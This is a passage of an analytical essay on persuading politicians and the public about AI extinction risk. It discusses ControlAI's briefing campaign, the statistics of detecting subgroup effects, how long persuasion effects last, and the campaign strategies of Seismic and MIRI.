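Since then, campaigners have asked politicians to take a position. The campaign group ControlAI began briefing British politicians in late 2024, when it had no contacts in Parliament. By May 2026, it had 125 supporters, 93 in Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) says that politicians in London increasingly think it should.

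Members of Torchbearer Community make the best argument that the briefings changed anything. The group collaborates with ControlAI and some ControlAI staff were among its founders, a conflict of interest the members acknowledge. By their figures, about 48.5% of politicians who hadn't supported the campaign before a meeting signed its statement afterward. They also compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and found that only two had recruited politicians as quickly, both with more resources.

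ControlAI recruited an impressive number of politicians, particularly since MPs and their staff had told it that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". The signatures are weaker evidence that it changed anyone's mind. Politicians who agree to a meeting about superintelligence are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email, and nobody recorded what they believed beforehand. Some may already have been worried and signed once someone asked them to.

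The wording also allows people to sign for different reasons. The statement says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company chief executives have called the risk of extinction a global priority, which is true whether or not they are right about the risk. It adds that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. A politician who thinks extinction is very unlikely but wants that promise kept could sign without much discomfort.

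Colleagues seem to have mattered as well. García Martínez, who gave the briefings for ControlAI, recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing others, and politicians found it easier to join once people they trusted had done so. Among the forecasters, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. García Martínez also noticed that party affected the meetings less than personal background, such as training in computer science, an interest in environmental problems or a child working in technology. These are one campaigner's impressions, but the one about party is consistent with the lack of party differences in Schiff and Schiff's experiment.

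Counts of meetings are even weaker evidence of persuasion. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* gives a total of 279 lawmakers briefed by March 2026, along with more than 90 US congressional offices. These figures measure the campaign's effort and access.

Researchers can test a briefing's effect by choosing at random who receives it. Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* is an interview with the political scientist Adam Zelizer, who briefed about 75 members of a Southern state legislature on real bills. Zelizer prepared briefings on 16 bills and picked four at random for each legislator, so he could compare support for each bill between legislators he had briefed on it and those he hadn't. ControlAI could do something similar by listing the politicians it hasn't contacted, approaching a random half first and comparing signatures across the two halves before approaching the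 rest. It would have to count everyone it approached, including those who refused a meeting, or the comparison would again favour people who were already interested. Because politicians talk to each other, the briefings could still have some influence on the half not yet approached.

Politicians can also change their votes without changing their beliefs. Bergan's *Contacting your legislator?* reports that, in a New Hampshire experiment on smoke-free workplaces, emails from constituents raised legislators' support on critical votes by about 20 percentage points. Emails about AI seem to have had much less effect so far. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent more than 10,000, and the Torchbearer members attribute about five to ten signatures to them, or at best one for every thousand emails.

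## Whether averages hide large effects in small groups

Most messages about AI risk move the average person only a little. Campaigners may hope that a small average hides a few people who move a great deal, because a campaign that found them could achieve much more with the same budget. This is mathematically possible. The average effect is the sum of each group's share of the audience multiplied by the effect on that group:

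average effect = (share of group 1 × effect on group 1) + (share of group 2 × effect on group 2) + …

An average of 2 points could come from any of these invented patterns:

| Pattern | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Everyone moves up 2 points | 100% × 2 |
| Half move up 3 points and half move up 1 | 50% × 3 + 50% × 1 |
| A tenth move up 20 points and nobody else moves | 10% × 20 + 90% × 0 |
| Three-fifths move up 10 points and the rest move down 10 | 60% × 10 − 40% × 10 |

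In the third pattern, a campaign that could find and reach only the receptive tenth would shift opinion ten times as much per person as one that reached everyone. In the fourth, the message shifts two in every five people in the opposite direction from the one intended.

If no group moves away from the message, the effect in any one group can't exceed the average effect divided by that group's share of the sample. P(doom) rose by about 1.3 points on average in the main AI Impacts poll, so it could have risen by at most about 13 points in a group making up a tenth of respondents, or about 5 points in a group making up a quarter. If P(doom) fell in some groups, it could have risen by more in others.

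### The Harvard average, group by group

The Harvard survey reported enough detail to split up its average of 6.4 points:

| Heard or read before | Share of audience | Mean shift | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 17% | +12 points | 2.0 points |
| A moderate amount | 35% | +10 points | 3.5 points |
| A great deal | 36% | +3 points | 1.1 points |
| Expert level | 11% | −4 points | −0.4 points |

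The contributions add up to slightly less than 6.4 because of rounding and because the table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing.

People who had heard a little or a moderate amount made up 52% of the audience and accounted for nearly 90% of the net shift. The shift was uneven, but far from confined to a tenth of the audience. Those who had heard a little moved furthest, but they accounted for only about a third of the net shift because there were so few of them. Those who had heard a moderate amount accounted for more than half.

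The survey had no control group, so it measured shifts in people's answers rather than the effects of the talk. If a wish to please the speaker added 3 points to everyone's answer, the talk itself would have done nothing to people who had heard a great deal, and the first two groups would account for more than all of the real effect. A uniform bias therefore makes the groups look more alike than they are, but a bias that is larger among newcomers, which is a real possibility here, makes them look more different.

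### Why differences between groups are hard to detect

A study can be large enough to measure an average effect well but far too small to compare groups. The reason is the standard error, roughly how far an estimate typically is from the true value by chance. If N people take part, half of them see the message, and their answers have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the average effect is 2σ/√N.

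Splitting the participants into two equal groups, such as men and women, halves the number of people used to estimate each effect, so each estimate's standard error is √2 times as large. Subtracting one estimate from the other combines their errors, which multiplies the standard error by √2 again. The difference between the groups therefore has a standard error of 4σ/√N, twice that of the average effect.

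The difference is also likely to be smaller than the average effect. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, takes half the size as a reasonable starting assumption. If a message moves people by 2 points on average, the difference would be 1 point, with an effect of 2.5 points in one half of the sample and 1.5 in the other. Because the difference is half as large as the average effect and has twice the standard error, its standard error is four times as large relative to its size. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so a study needs 4² = 16 times as many people to estimate the difference with the same relative precision as the average effect.

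The figure of 16 depends on that assumption. Gelman calculates that four times the sample is enough if one half moves three times as far as the other. If only one half moves, the original sample is enough.

The jobs experiment by Battiston and colleagues shows what these formulas mean for a large study. The control group had 3,304 people, 64% of whom wanted politicians to intervene, and about 2,700 people read each speech. The standard error of a speech's average effect on that question is then:

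√(0.64 × 0.36 × (1/3,304 + 1/2,700)) ≈ 0.0125, or 1.25 points

The published p-value for the optimistic speech implies almost the same figure. The standard error for a difference between two halves of the sample is about 2.5 points.

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, which requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors. The experiment by Battiston and colleagues could therefore reliably detect an average effect of 3.5 points, but a difference between two halves of the sample only if it was about 7 points. The pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points on average, so one half would have had to move by about 10 points and the other by about 3 for the study to be likely to detect the difference. Battiston and colleagues report no significant difference by ideology, but a gap of 5 points between left and right could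 still exist, since a study of this size would miss it about half the time.

The table below gives the smallest effects that experiments of different sizes can reliably detect, for a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly:

| People in the experiment | Average effect | Difference between two halves | Difference between a tenth and the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 points | 18 points | 30 points |
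| 6,000 | 3.6 points | 7.2 points | 12 points |
| 24,000 | 1.8 points | 3.6 points | 6 points |
| 96,000 | 0.9 points | 1.8 points | 3 points |

An experiment with 6,000 people can detect an average effect of 3.6 points. Detecting a 1.8-point difference between the effects in two halves of the sample takes 96,000 people, 16 times as many.

But judging by the same table, large studies are less likely to miss the most extreme differences between groups. If a tenth of the public moved by 20 points and nobody else moved, an experiment with 6,000 people would almost certainly find the difference, provided the researchers had asked about the trait that sets those people apart, even though it could easily miss the average effect of 2 points. The differences that go undetected are mostly moderate, such as an effect of 3 points in one half of the public and 1 point in the other.

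### Where false differences come from

Small studies still report plenty of subgroup differences, many of which are probably wrong. Gelman calculated in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) that a study with an 80% chance of detecting its average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting a difference between two halves of its sample that is half as large as that effect. When the study does detect one, its estimate is on average more than three times too big, because only an exaggerated estimate can pass the significance test. With the standard errors in the jobs example, a true difference of 1.75 points would, if detected, be estimated at about 6 points.

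Researchers also usually look at more than one trait, and each extra test raises the chance of at least one fluke. That chance is nearly one in four for the five traits in Georgiadis's study, 40% for ten independent tests (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 64% for 20. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, suggests that testing many traits may be the main reason so many published studies find differences between groups. In its example, a researcher gets a disappointing p-value of 0.14, then splits the sample by the age of the participants' fathers and gets 0.048.

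Another common mistake is to test the message separately in each group, find a significant effect in one and not in the other, and conclude that the groups differ. Gelman's *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"* gives the example of two estimated effects, 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first is significant and the second is not, but the difference of 15 has a standard error of 14 and could easily be due to chance.

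A real example comes from the political scientist Alexander Coppock (2021), in a draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*. Coppock and two colleagues randomly assigned people to read, or not to read, a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul arguing for a flat tax. They then measured support for the idea on a seven-point scale, both in an online sample and among people who work in or around policymaking:

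| Sample | Republicans | Democrats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | +1.13 (standard error 0.20) | +0.54 (0.15) | 0.59 (0.25) |
| Policy professionals | +0.52 (0.25) | +0.29 (0.20) | 0.23 (0.32) |

Among the professionals, the article had a statistically significant effect on Republicans but not on Democrats. The difference between the two effects is smaller than its standard error, so these results don't show that the article persuaded only Republicans. In the online sample, the article clearly persuaded both parties, and the difference between them was significant.

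The right approach is to test the difference itself, d in the equation for moderators given at the start. Even in medicine, where subgroup claims can decide who gets a drug, researchers have often failed to do this. *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor* cites four reviews of clinical trials, covering 1985 to 2006, in which 6% to 43% of trials reported such a test.

Kestin and Soares did test the difference at Harvard, by correlating people's familiarity with the size of their shifts. The correlation was −0.38, but with 89 people the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.55, so the link could be much weaker than the one measured that evening.

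One group's support can also rise by more percentage points than another's without that group being more open to the argument. Suppose a message multiplies everyone's odds of supporting regulation by 1.5. Support would rise 10 points in a group that starts at 50%, but only about 3 points in a group that starts at 90%.

### People who move the other way

In the main AI Impacts poll, 20% of people raised their P(doom) after reading an argument and 15% lowered it. The arguments may have persuaded some people and made others more skeptical, or much of this change may have been noise, as suggested earlier.

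A control group that answers the question twice without reading an argument can help to separate the two explanations. If each person's change is the effect of the message plus a random error, and the two are unrelated, then:

variance of changes with the message = variance of the effects + variance of the random errors

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. The control group's changes contain only random error, so they provide the last term.

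Suppose changes in the control group have a standard deviation of 12 points. If a message raises everybody's P(doom) by exactly 2 points, changes in the message group will have the same standard deviation. With errors that follow a bell curve, about 43% of people in that group will still give a lower number the second time. If the message instead raises P(doom) by 20 points for a tenth of people and has no effect on the rest, the effects have a standard deviation of 6 points. The standard deviation of changes in the message group then rises to √(12² + 6²), or 13.4 points.

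Telling 13.4 from 12 would take about 700 people in each group, and probably more in practice because some real answers change by very large amounts. Researchers can use this test without guessing which trait the receptive people share, which is its advantage. But it can only show that some people move more than others, not who they are. It also assumes that the message doesn't make people's answers more erratic, which an unfamiliar argument might well do.

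AI Impacts had no such control group, so we can't tell how many of the 15% really became less worried. *Just the Facts* did include one in its experiments on conspiracy theories. After an AI system argued against a theory they believed, 23.1% of people went from thinking it was more likely true than false to thinking it was more likely false than true. Only 1.5% did in the control group, who chatted with the system about something irrelevant, such as cats and dogs, so random error explains very few of those reversals.

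### How much groups differ on other subjects

Few large experiments have tested who responds to arguments about AI risk, so research on other political subjects is the best guide to how much groups usually differ. Coppock's *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) draws on many randomised experiments and argues that people from opposing groups respond to information in the same direction and by about the same amount. If Democrats start at 70% support for a policy and Republicans at 30%, a good argument might move them to 74% and 34%, leaving the gap between them unchanged.

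The draft distinguishes a strong form of this claim, that information has exactly the same effect on everyone, from a weak form, that information doesn't move groups in opposite directions. Coppock accepts that the strong form is false, but the book's experiments show no exceptions to the weak form. The weak form matters more for the arithmetic above, because if messages rarely backfire on a whole group, a small average limits how far any sizeable group can have moved.

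Coppock uses "about the same" quite loosely, however. In the online flat tax experiment, Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats, which the draft calls a mild difference. It is mild for someone worried that arguments drive the parties apart, because both moved towards the article's position. But a campaigner with a limited budget might think a group that moves twice as far is well worth finding. The gap also seems to have widened, since 80% of the effect remained among Republicans ten days later, compared with 58% among Democrats.

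Coppock's main exception is the party endorsement, which, unlike information, can move the two sides in opposite directions. In experiments on public health messages, Baxter-King and colleagues (2025) similarly found that endorsements polarised people, put them off or did nothing, while information, when it worked, moved both parties by similar amounts.

Political advertising shows the same pattern on a larger scale. *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments with 34,000 people, testing 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign. The experiments examined whether small average effects hid large effects in particular circumstances. The effects were small regardless of who sent the advertisement or who received it.

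#### Climate messages

Climate change is a closer comparison, since it is also a large risk that people can't easily see. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel and colleagues, 2026) tested ten messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans, using the same questions for each so that they could be compared fairly. Six of the messages changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none of the ten increased donations to environmental causes. The effects varied little between the parties, contrary to theories that certain messages suit certain audiences.

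According to Fabio Giglietto's online summary of *A registered report megastudy*, 12 of 90 tests for differences between the parties' responses were significant, compared with the four or five expected by chance. So the parties probably do respond differently to some of the messages. Of the 90 tests for differences by prior concern about climate change, 26 were significant, and people who were already concerned tended to move more.

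Taken alone, each test of party differences is weaker evidence than it sounds. According to the summary, the study had a better than 99% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.1 standard deviations. But the difference between the effects in two halves of the sample has double the standard error, so the study could reliably detect a party difference only if it was at least about 0.13 standard deviations, which is larger than the average effect itself. Very large party differences would still have shown up repeatedly across 90 tests, and they didn't.

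In the jobs experiment, Battiston and colleagues found that a message had more effect on people whose views it contradicted. The climate messages had more effect on people who already agreed, even though they had less room to move. Possibly people who are already concerned trust climate scientists more, and this outweighs their having less to learn. Prior belief may well affect how people respond to arguments about AI risk too, but this evidence is too mixed to be confident about the direction.

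#### Choosing a different message for each group

Groups that respond similarly to most messages might still differ in which message persuades them most. MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes an experiment on this by Tappin and colleagues (2023). They showed more than 23,000 people video advertisements about either an immigration bill or universal basic income, and used the results to train a model to predict which advertisement works best on whom. They then tested the model on more than 5,000 new people, comparing its choices with the best single advertisement and with one picked at random.

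Choosing each person's advertisement by one trait, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the single best advertisement. Using more traits, such as age and moral values, did not increase the benefit. The benefit varied a lot between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign.

The 70% gain is small in absolute terms, so it doesn't show that averages hide large effects. If the best single advertisement moved people by 3 points, the targeted ones would move them by about 5. Tappin and colleagues tested their targeting on new people, which guards against the exaggeration described earlier. Their first stage had 23,000 participants, which few campaigns on AI risk could afford.

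Experiments in which language models write the messages have mostly found less benefit from tailoring them to the reader. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, and customised messages did no better than one generic message. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found that targeted messages had no advantage over the best untargeted message. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found a small benefit from matching political advertisements to people's personalities, but it measured the advertisements' appeal, not their effect on people's views.

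#### Conspiracy theories

The dialogues in *Just the Facts* had much larger effects than any of these messages, which makes differences between groups easier to find. In the second experiment, arguing with the AI system reduced belief by about 13 points on a 0–100 scale more than an irrelevant chat did. The table shows how much larger or smaller this effect was for different people. The rows marked "per step" compare people one standard deviation apart.

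| Trait | Difference in effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | +8.3 points | 2.8 to 13.9 |
| Republicans compared with Democrats | −4.5 points | −10.2 to 1.2 |
| Education, per step | −2.6 points | −5.3 to 0.1 |
| Age, per step | −0.4 points | −3.3 to 2.5 |
| Strength of belief beforehand, per step | −0.9 points | −3.8 to 2.0 |
| Having heard counterarguments before, per step | −0.7 points | −3.5 to 2.1 |
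| Thinking those counterarguments weak, per step | −3.5 points | −6.4 to −0.6 |

The gender difference had a p-value of 0.003 in one experiment, but it did not appear in the paper's other experiment or in either of two earlier ones that used the same method. Readers who saw only that experiment might have concluded that women are much easier to talk out of conspiracy theories. Georgiadis's finding that women moved further on AI risk also comes from one study, with a smaller gap and no control group, so it could easily fail to replicate too.

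The study found no significant difference by party, but the interval includes an effect on Republicans 10 points smaller than the effect on Democrats, which would be a very large gap. The study compared only 336 people who had the full dialogue with 203 in the control group.

The row on counterarguments is relevant to the main finding from Harvard. Before talking to the AI system, participants said how many arguments against their theory they had heard, and the experiment had a control group, so the test avoids two of the Harvard survey's main weaknesses. It found no sign that people who had heard more arguments moved less. Given the interval, someone two standard deviations more exposed could still have moved 7 points less, so the result doesn't rule out a newcomer effect. Unlike a speaker giving the same talk to everyone, the AI system tailored its case to each person's stated reasons,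 and may have raised arguments that were new even to people who had heard many.

Trust in AI was the one moderator that held up. Across three pooled experiments with 2,594 people, each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale went with an effect about 2 points larger. The pattern was similar in all three experiments, but it took the large pooled sample to show it convincingly. Even people with fairly low trust moved by nearly 11 points.

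This evidence makes it reasonable to start by assuming that demographic groups will respond to a warning about AI in the same direction, with effects that rarely differ by much more than a factor of two. Responses could vary more with familiarity. Nearly every American adult has heard arguments about taxes and immigration, while many have never heard the case that AI could cause human extinction. Experiments on familiar topics may therefore include too few people new to the arguments to show how much familiarity matters.

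### A study that could settle it for AI risk

An easy first step would be to break down Hoes and Gilardi's averages by gender and ideology. If the treatment and control groups in each experiment were equal in size and answers had a standard deviation of one point, pooling the first and third experiments could reliably detect a difference of about 0.18 points between two halves of the sample. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability by about a quarter of a point, so the pooled data would have a good chance of showing whether one gender, or one political side, moved twice as far as the other. The data couldn't show whether newcomers to the arguments responded differently unless the survey also asked what people had heard before.

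Researchers running a new experiment should ask people about their familiarity, P(doom) and the other traits before showing them a message. They would then randomly assign people to read either a case for AI risk or an equally long text on an unrelated subject, and ask for P(doom) again. The second group's answers would show how much the average and spread of P(doom) change without any argument about AI.

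The researchers would also have to decide in advance how large a difference is worth knowing about. *Methodological criteria for the assessment of moderators in systematic reviews*, a set of standards agreed by specialists in medical research, recommends this because a failure to find a difference means little unless the study could have detected one that matters. Suppose that campaigners would change their plans for a difference of 3 points in P(doom), that answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, and that people's first and second answers have a correlation of 0.8. Taking the first answer into account leaves a standard deviation of 25 × √(1 − 0.8²), or 15 points. The required sample for comparing two halves is then:

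N = (2.8 × 4 × 15 ÷ 3)² ≈ 3,100 people

Without the first answer, the study would need about 8,700 people. Comparing a tenth of the sample with everyone else would also take about 8,700, even with the first answer. If newcomers made up only a tenth of the sample, the researchers could screen people beforehand and recruit equal numbers of newcomers and others, bringing the number needed back to about 3,100. A study of that size is practical, since Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment was larger.

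The researchers should name one or two main comparisons before collecting data, and familiarity is an obvious choice. They could still look for unexpected differences but would need to check any they found on new people. *Interaction analysis of subgroup effects in randomized trials* similarly recommends following up a promising subgroup result in a clinical trial with a new trial designed around that subgroup.

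A study would need several texts, chosen at random for each person, to show whether newcomers respond more to the case for AI risk in general. With only one text, a difference between groups might reflect a quirk of that text. Asking everyone again a few weeks later would show whether any difference lasts.

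## Choosing whom to address

The audience that moves furthest isn't always the best one for a campaign to address. It may be small, expensive to reach, quick to forget or unable to affect the outcome. A rough expression for an audience's value takes all of this into account:

value = people reached × shift per person × share of the shift that lasts × influence on the outcome ÷ cost

"People reached" means people who take in the message, not everyone a campaign sends it to. The share that lasts is measured on the day of the decision the campaign wants to affect, such as a vote on a bill. Influence is how much one person's change of mind matters to that decision, with an ordinary voter counting as 1.

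Suppose a campaign has $100,000 and can spend it on online videos or on private briefings for officials. All the inputs below are invented:

| Invented input | Videos for the public | Briefings for officials |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 500,000 | 50 |
| Shift per person | 2 points | 20 points |
| Share of the shift that lasts | 10% | 50% |
| Influence of each person | 1 | 500 |
| Product, in voters' worth of lasting change | 1,000 | 2,500 |
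| Cost of one voter's worth | $100 | $40 |

The briefings do better than the videos, but only because of the guess that one official matters as much as 500 voters. If the figure were 200, the two options would be equally good, and if it were 100, the videos would be twice as good.

Because the expression is a product, dividing any of the officials' other inputs by 2.5 would also produce a tie, such as by reducing the shift from 20 points to 8. But influence is the input most likely to reverse the ranking, because a campaigner could easily be wrong about it by a factor of ten or a hundred. An official with the deciding vote on a committee may matter more than 10,000 voters, and an official whose party leaders have already decided may matter hardly more than a single voter.

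Voters' influence also varies. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public doesn't rank an issue highly, elites and institutions mostly determine policy. A voter who supports regulating AI but never considers it when voting might therefore count as 0.1 instead of 1.

Averages can also hide whether the people who change their minds are the ones with influence. Suppose half of an audience moves 10 points but never votes, and the other half votes but doesn't move. The average shift is 5 points and the average influence is 0.5, yet addressing this audience would not help a campaign about an election. Newcomers to AI risk could be a mild case if people who have heard little about AI also pay little attention to politics. Working out each group's value separately and adding up the results is safer.

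### Getting the message to people

Researchers usually pay people to read a message, so their experiments measure how much opinions shift among people a campaign has already reached. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, show how much this matters. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. With some voters, the chatbot quietly argued for eight weeks against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation with one that openly argued with them.

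The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points. Part of the reason is that 40% of the people with the quietly persuasive chatbot never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen. If those people didn't move at all, the rest moved by about 0.06 standard deviations, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. So a passing remark also seems to persuade much less than a conversation on the subject.

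Tappin argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that researchers pay too much attention to how persuasive a message is and too little to how many people see it. A video that moves 2 million viewers by 1 point has ten times the total effect of one that moves 20,000 viewers by 10 points. Campaigners who spend months perfecting a script may therefore gain less than they would by reaching more people.

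### How long a change of mind lasts

Most of the effect of a single message fades. The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). British participants had a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with an AI system or a person who tried to change their mind about a policy. The human persuaders included champion debaters and professional canvassers. Immediately afterwards, the AI systems had moved people by 12.9 points and the humans by 7.3. About ten months later, the AI effect was down to 1.9 points and the human effect to 0.4, which could easily be zero.

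More of the persuasive effect remains in studies with shorter follow-ups. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of a chatbot conversation about British politics remained after a month. Velez and colleagues also tested a chatbot that praised social media, and about 60% of its effect remained after three weeks.

| Message | Time since the message | Share of the effect left |
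|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on social media (Velez and colleagues) | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Chatbot on British politics (*The Levers of Political Persuasion*) | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Speech on AI and jobs (Battiston and colleagues) | 2 months | None detected |
| AI system on British policies (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues) | About 10 months | 14% |
| Human persuader on the same policies (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues) | About 10 months | 5%, possibly zero |

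Effects seem to fade quickly at first and more slowly later. If 40% of an effect survived each month, only 0.01% would be left after ten months, compared with the 14% in the table. This comparison assumes that effects in different studies fade in the same way, which they may not.

Campaigns repeat their messages in the hope of making up for fading effects, but there is little evidence on whether the effects of repeated messages add up. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of a short article or video clip can last up to a week. They also estimated that an experiment would need an unrealistic number of people to detect whether the effects of repeated exposure to partisan media accumulate, and that testing this within subgroups would be harder still.

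A campaign that wants signatures tonight can ignore how quickly opinion shifts fade, but one that wants a law in two years should perhaps assume that a tenth of the initial shift will remain, unless it plans to go back to the same people. However, none of the studies in the table is about existential risk. A startling new idea might have a more lasting effect than an argument about a familiar policy, especially if people keep seeing it in the news.

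### Getting people to act

Changing someone's opinion and getting them to act seem to be largely separate tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with nearly 15,000 British adults to test whether AI systems could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear war, child poverty and facial recognition. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. People the AI tried to persuade were more likely to sign than people who had chatted with an AI system about something neutral, by 12.8 points in one experiment and 19.7 points in the other.

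The versions of the conversation that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Of eight strategies, giving people facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures (16.2 points). A mixture of techniques, including asking people for small commitments and helping them plan what they would do, was the best for getting signatures (23.7 points). The correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signatures was close to zero in both experiments, but one experiment had only 15 versions and the other eight, so a moderate correlation could have gone unnoticed.

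The results by prior support are the most useful for choosing an audience. Opinions shifted mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while the increase in signatures came mainly from people who had. Ceiling effects don't seem to explain the difference. This analysis wasn't preregistered, but the pattern makes sense, since supporters have little left to learn and may only need somebody to ask them to sign. A campaign would then seek signatures from sympathisers and try to change minds among everyone else.

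These actions took little effort, the people who took them were being paid to take part in the conversation, and none of the petitions was about AI causing human extinction. The results are therefore weak evidence that the number of people who phone their representative or join a march would increase as much.

A signature still counts after the signer has lost interest, but the willingness to act may not last. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues let people donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and a conversation with an AI system raised donations by 21 pence on average. When the researchers offered a new chance to donate four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect.

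### People who agree but have other priorities

Many voters already believe that AI could end humanity but don't consider it a top issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI.

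These figures imply that about 2% of voters both expected extinction and named AI as a top issue. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. Rounding makes the figures uncertain, but voters who think AI will probably end humanity seem little more likely than others to treat it as a priority.

Another argument that AI is dangerous won't help much with these voters. They may think the danger is far off or that nobody can do anything about it, or they may have given an answer they had barely thought about. A campaign might do better to tell them about a bill and whom to call. That would raise the issue's salience for them, and so increase their influence in the expression, without changing their P(doom).

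Other polling makes AI look more important to voters. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that AI is a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion, according to Blue Rose Research. Blue Rose has also ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, which is consistent with the Gizmodo report if guns, climate change and abortion rank even lower. The importance people give to AI can also change quickly. In the 2026 interview *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, the host of ChinaTalk says that attention to AI feels very different from six months earlier.

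### Start with the harms people already see

Seismic's strategy is to build public pressure around jobs, children and relationships, then direct it towards rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. It bases this partly on its own message test, in which jobs and children ranked highest and extinction lowest. Trippenbach and colleagues add that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the famous warnings, and that searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until reports of suicides linked to chatbots in August 2025.

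They think a harm like this could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could later apply the same measures to more dangerous systems. They draw on the example of environmental policy, where campaigns on air quality, biodiversity and energy security eventually merged into one agenda.

Politicians may stop at the first step. A legislature upset about chatbots and children can set a minimum age and do nothing more. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that getting from everyday harms to broad rules is "contingent" on campaigners deliberately connecting the two. They also warn that companies could dismiss the campaign as a moral panic.

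*The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, influenced public opinion, which is an awkward exception to the paper's claim that extinction is too abstract to move people. The paper's explanation is that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. If that is right, AI takeover may become easier to imagine as real systems misbehave, and the ranking from October 2025 may already be out of date.

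To support this strategy, researchers would need to show that a message about jobs or children increases support for testing and audits, not only for age limits, and makes people rank AI higher among their concerns. None of the studies described so far measures this. The Engagious scripts, which moved from familiar harms to catastrophe, come closest, but they were tested without a comparison group.

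### State the extinction case directly

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a worldwide halt to the development of the most advanced AI, and thinks campaigners should say why in plain words. According to *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, its main audience is policymakers and their staff, followed by the people who advise them, particularly on national security. It also tries to reach the public, because elected politicians want to please voters. It doesn't expect to convince most recognised AI experts and doesn't think it has to.

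MIRI's best argument is that politicians bargain, so a modest request tends to end in a token law. MIRI thinks politicians will pass a strong enough law only if they understand that the alternative is everyone's death, including their own children's. If MIRI is right, a message that wins more supporters for weaker measures could score well on every input in the expression except influence on the outcome that matters.

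In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argues that listeners take cues from the speaker, so people who sound embarrassed about the danger teach others to dismiss it. He describes a dinner where the other guests cautiously suggested that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. An elected official replied that a bigger worry was superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

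Soares's other evidence is the praise his book received before publication. He and his co-author approached seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. This shows that the book appealed to most of them, but not that it changed their minds, and Soares acknowledges that most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. MIRI (2025) reports that several members of Congress said the book had a valuable impact on their thinking. That is better evidence of persuasion, though politicians often praise books out of politeness.

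The veto of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety reports from AI companies, shows how little such episodes can prove. One of the bill's drafters concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that it had been too timid, because politicians took it for ordinary regulation of a young industry. Soares accepts that the episode doesn't show which view is right, since both people could fit the veto to what they already thought.

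A direct test would randomly give officials a blunt or a mild warning about AI risk, then measure their support for strong measures and whether they agree to another meeting. Both outcomes matter because bluntness might persuade some officials and make others unwilling to meet again. MIRI cites no such test. Schiff and Schiff's emails to state legislators show that such an experiment is possible, but they compared stories with facts, not blunt warnings with mild ones. In late 2025, MIRI expected its spending for the year to total about $7.1 million and said it still needed to hire someone to measure which arguments work.

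### Avoid a mass movement

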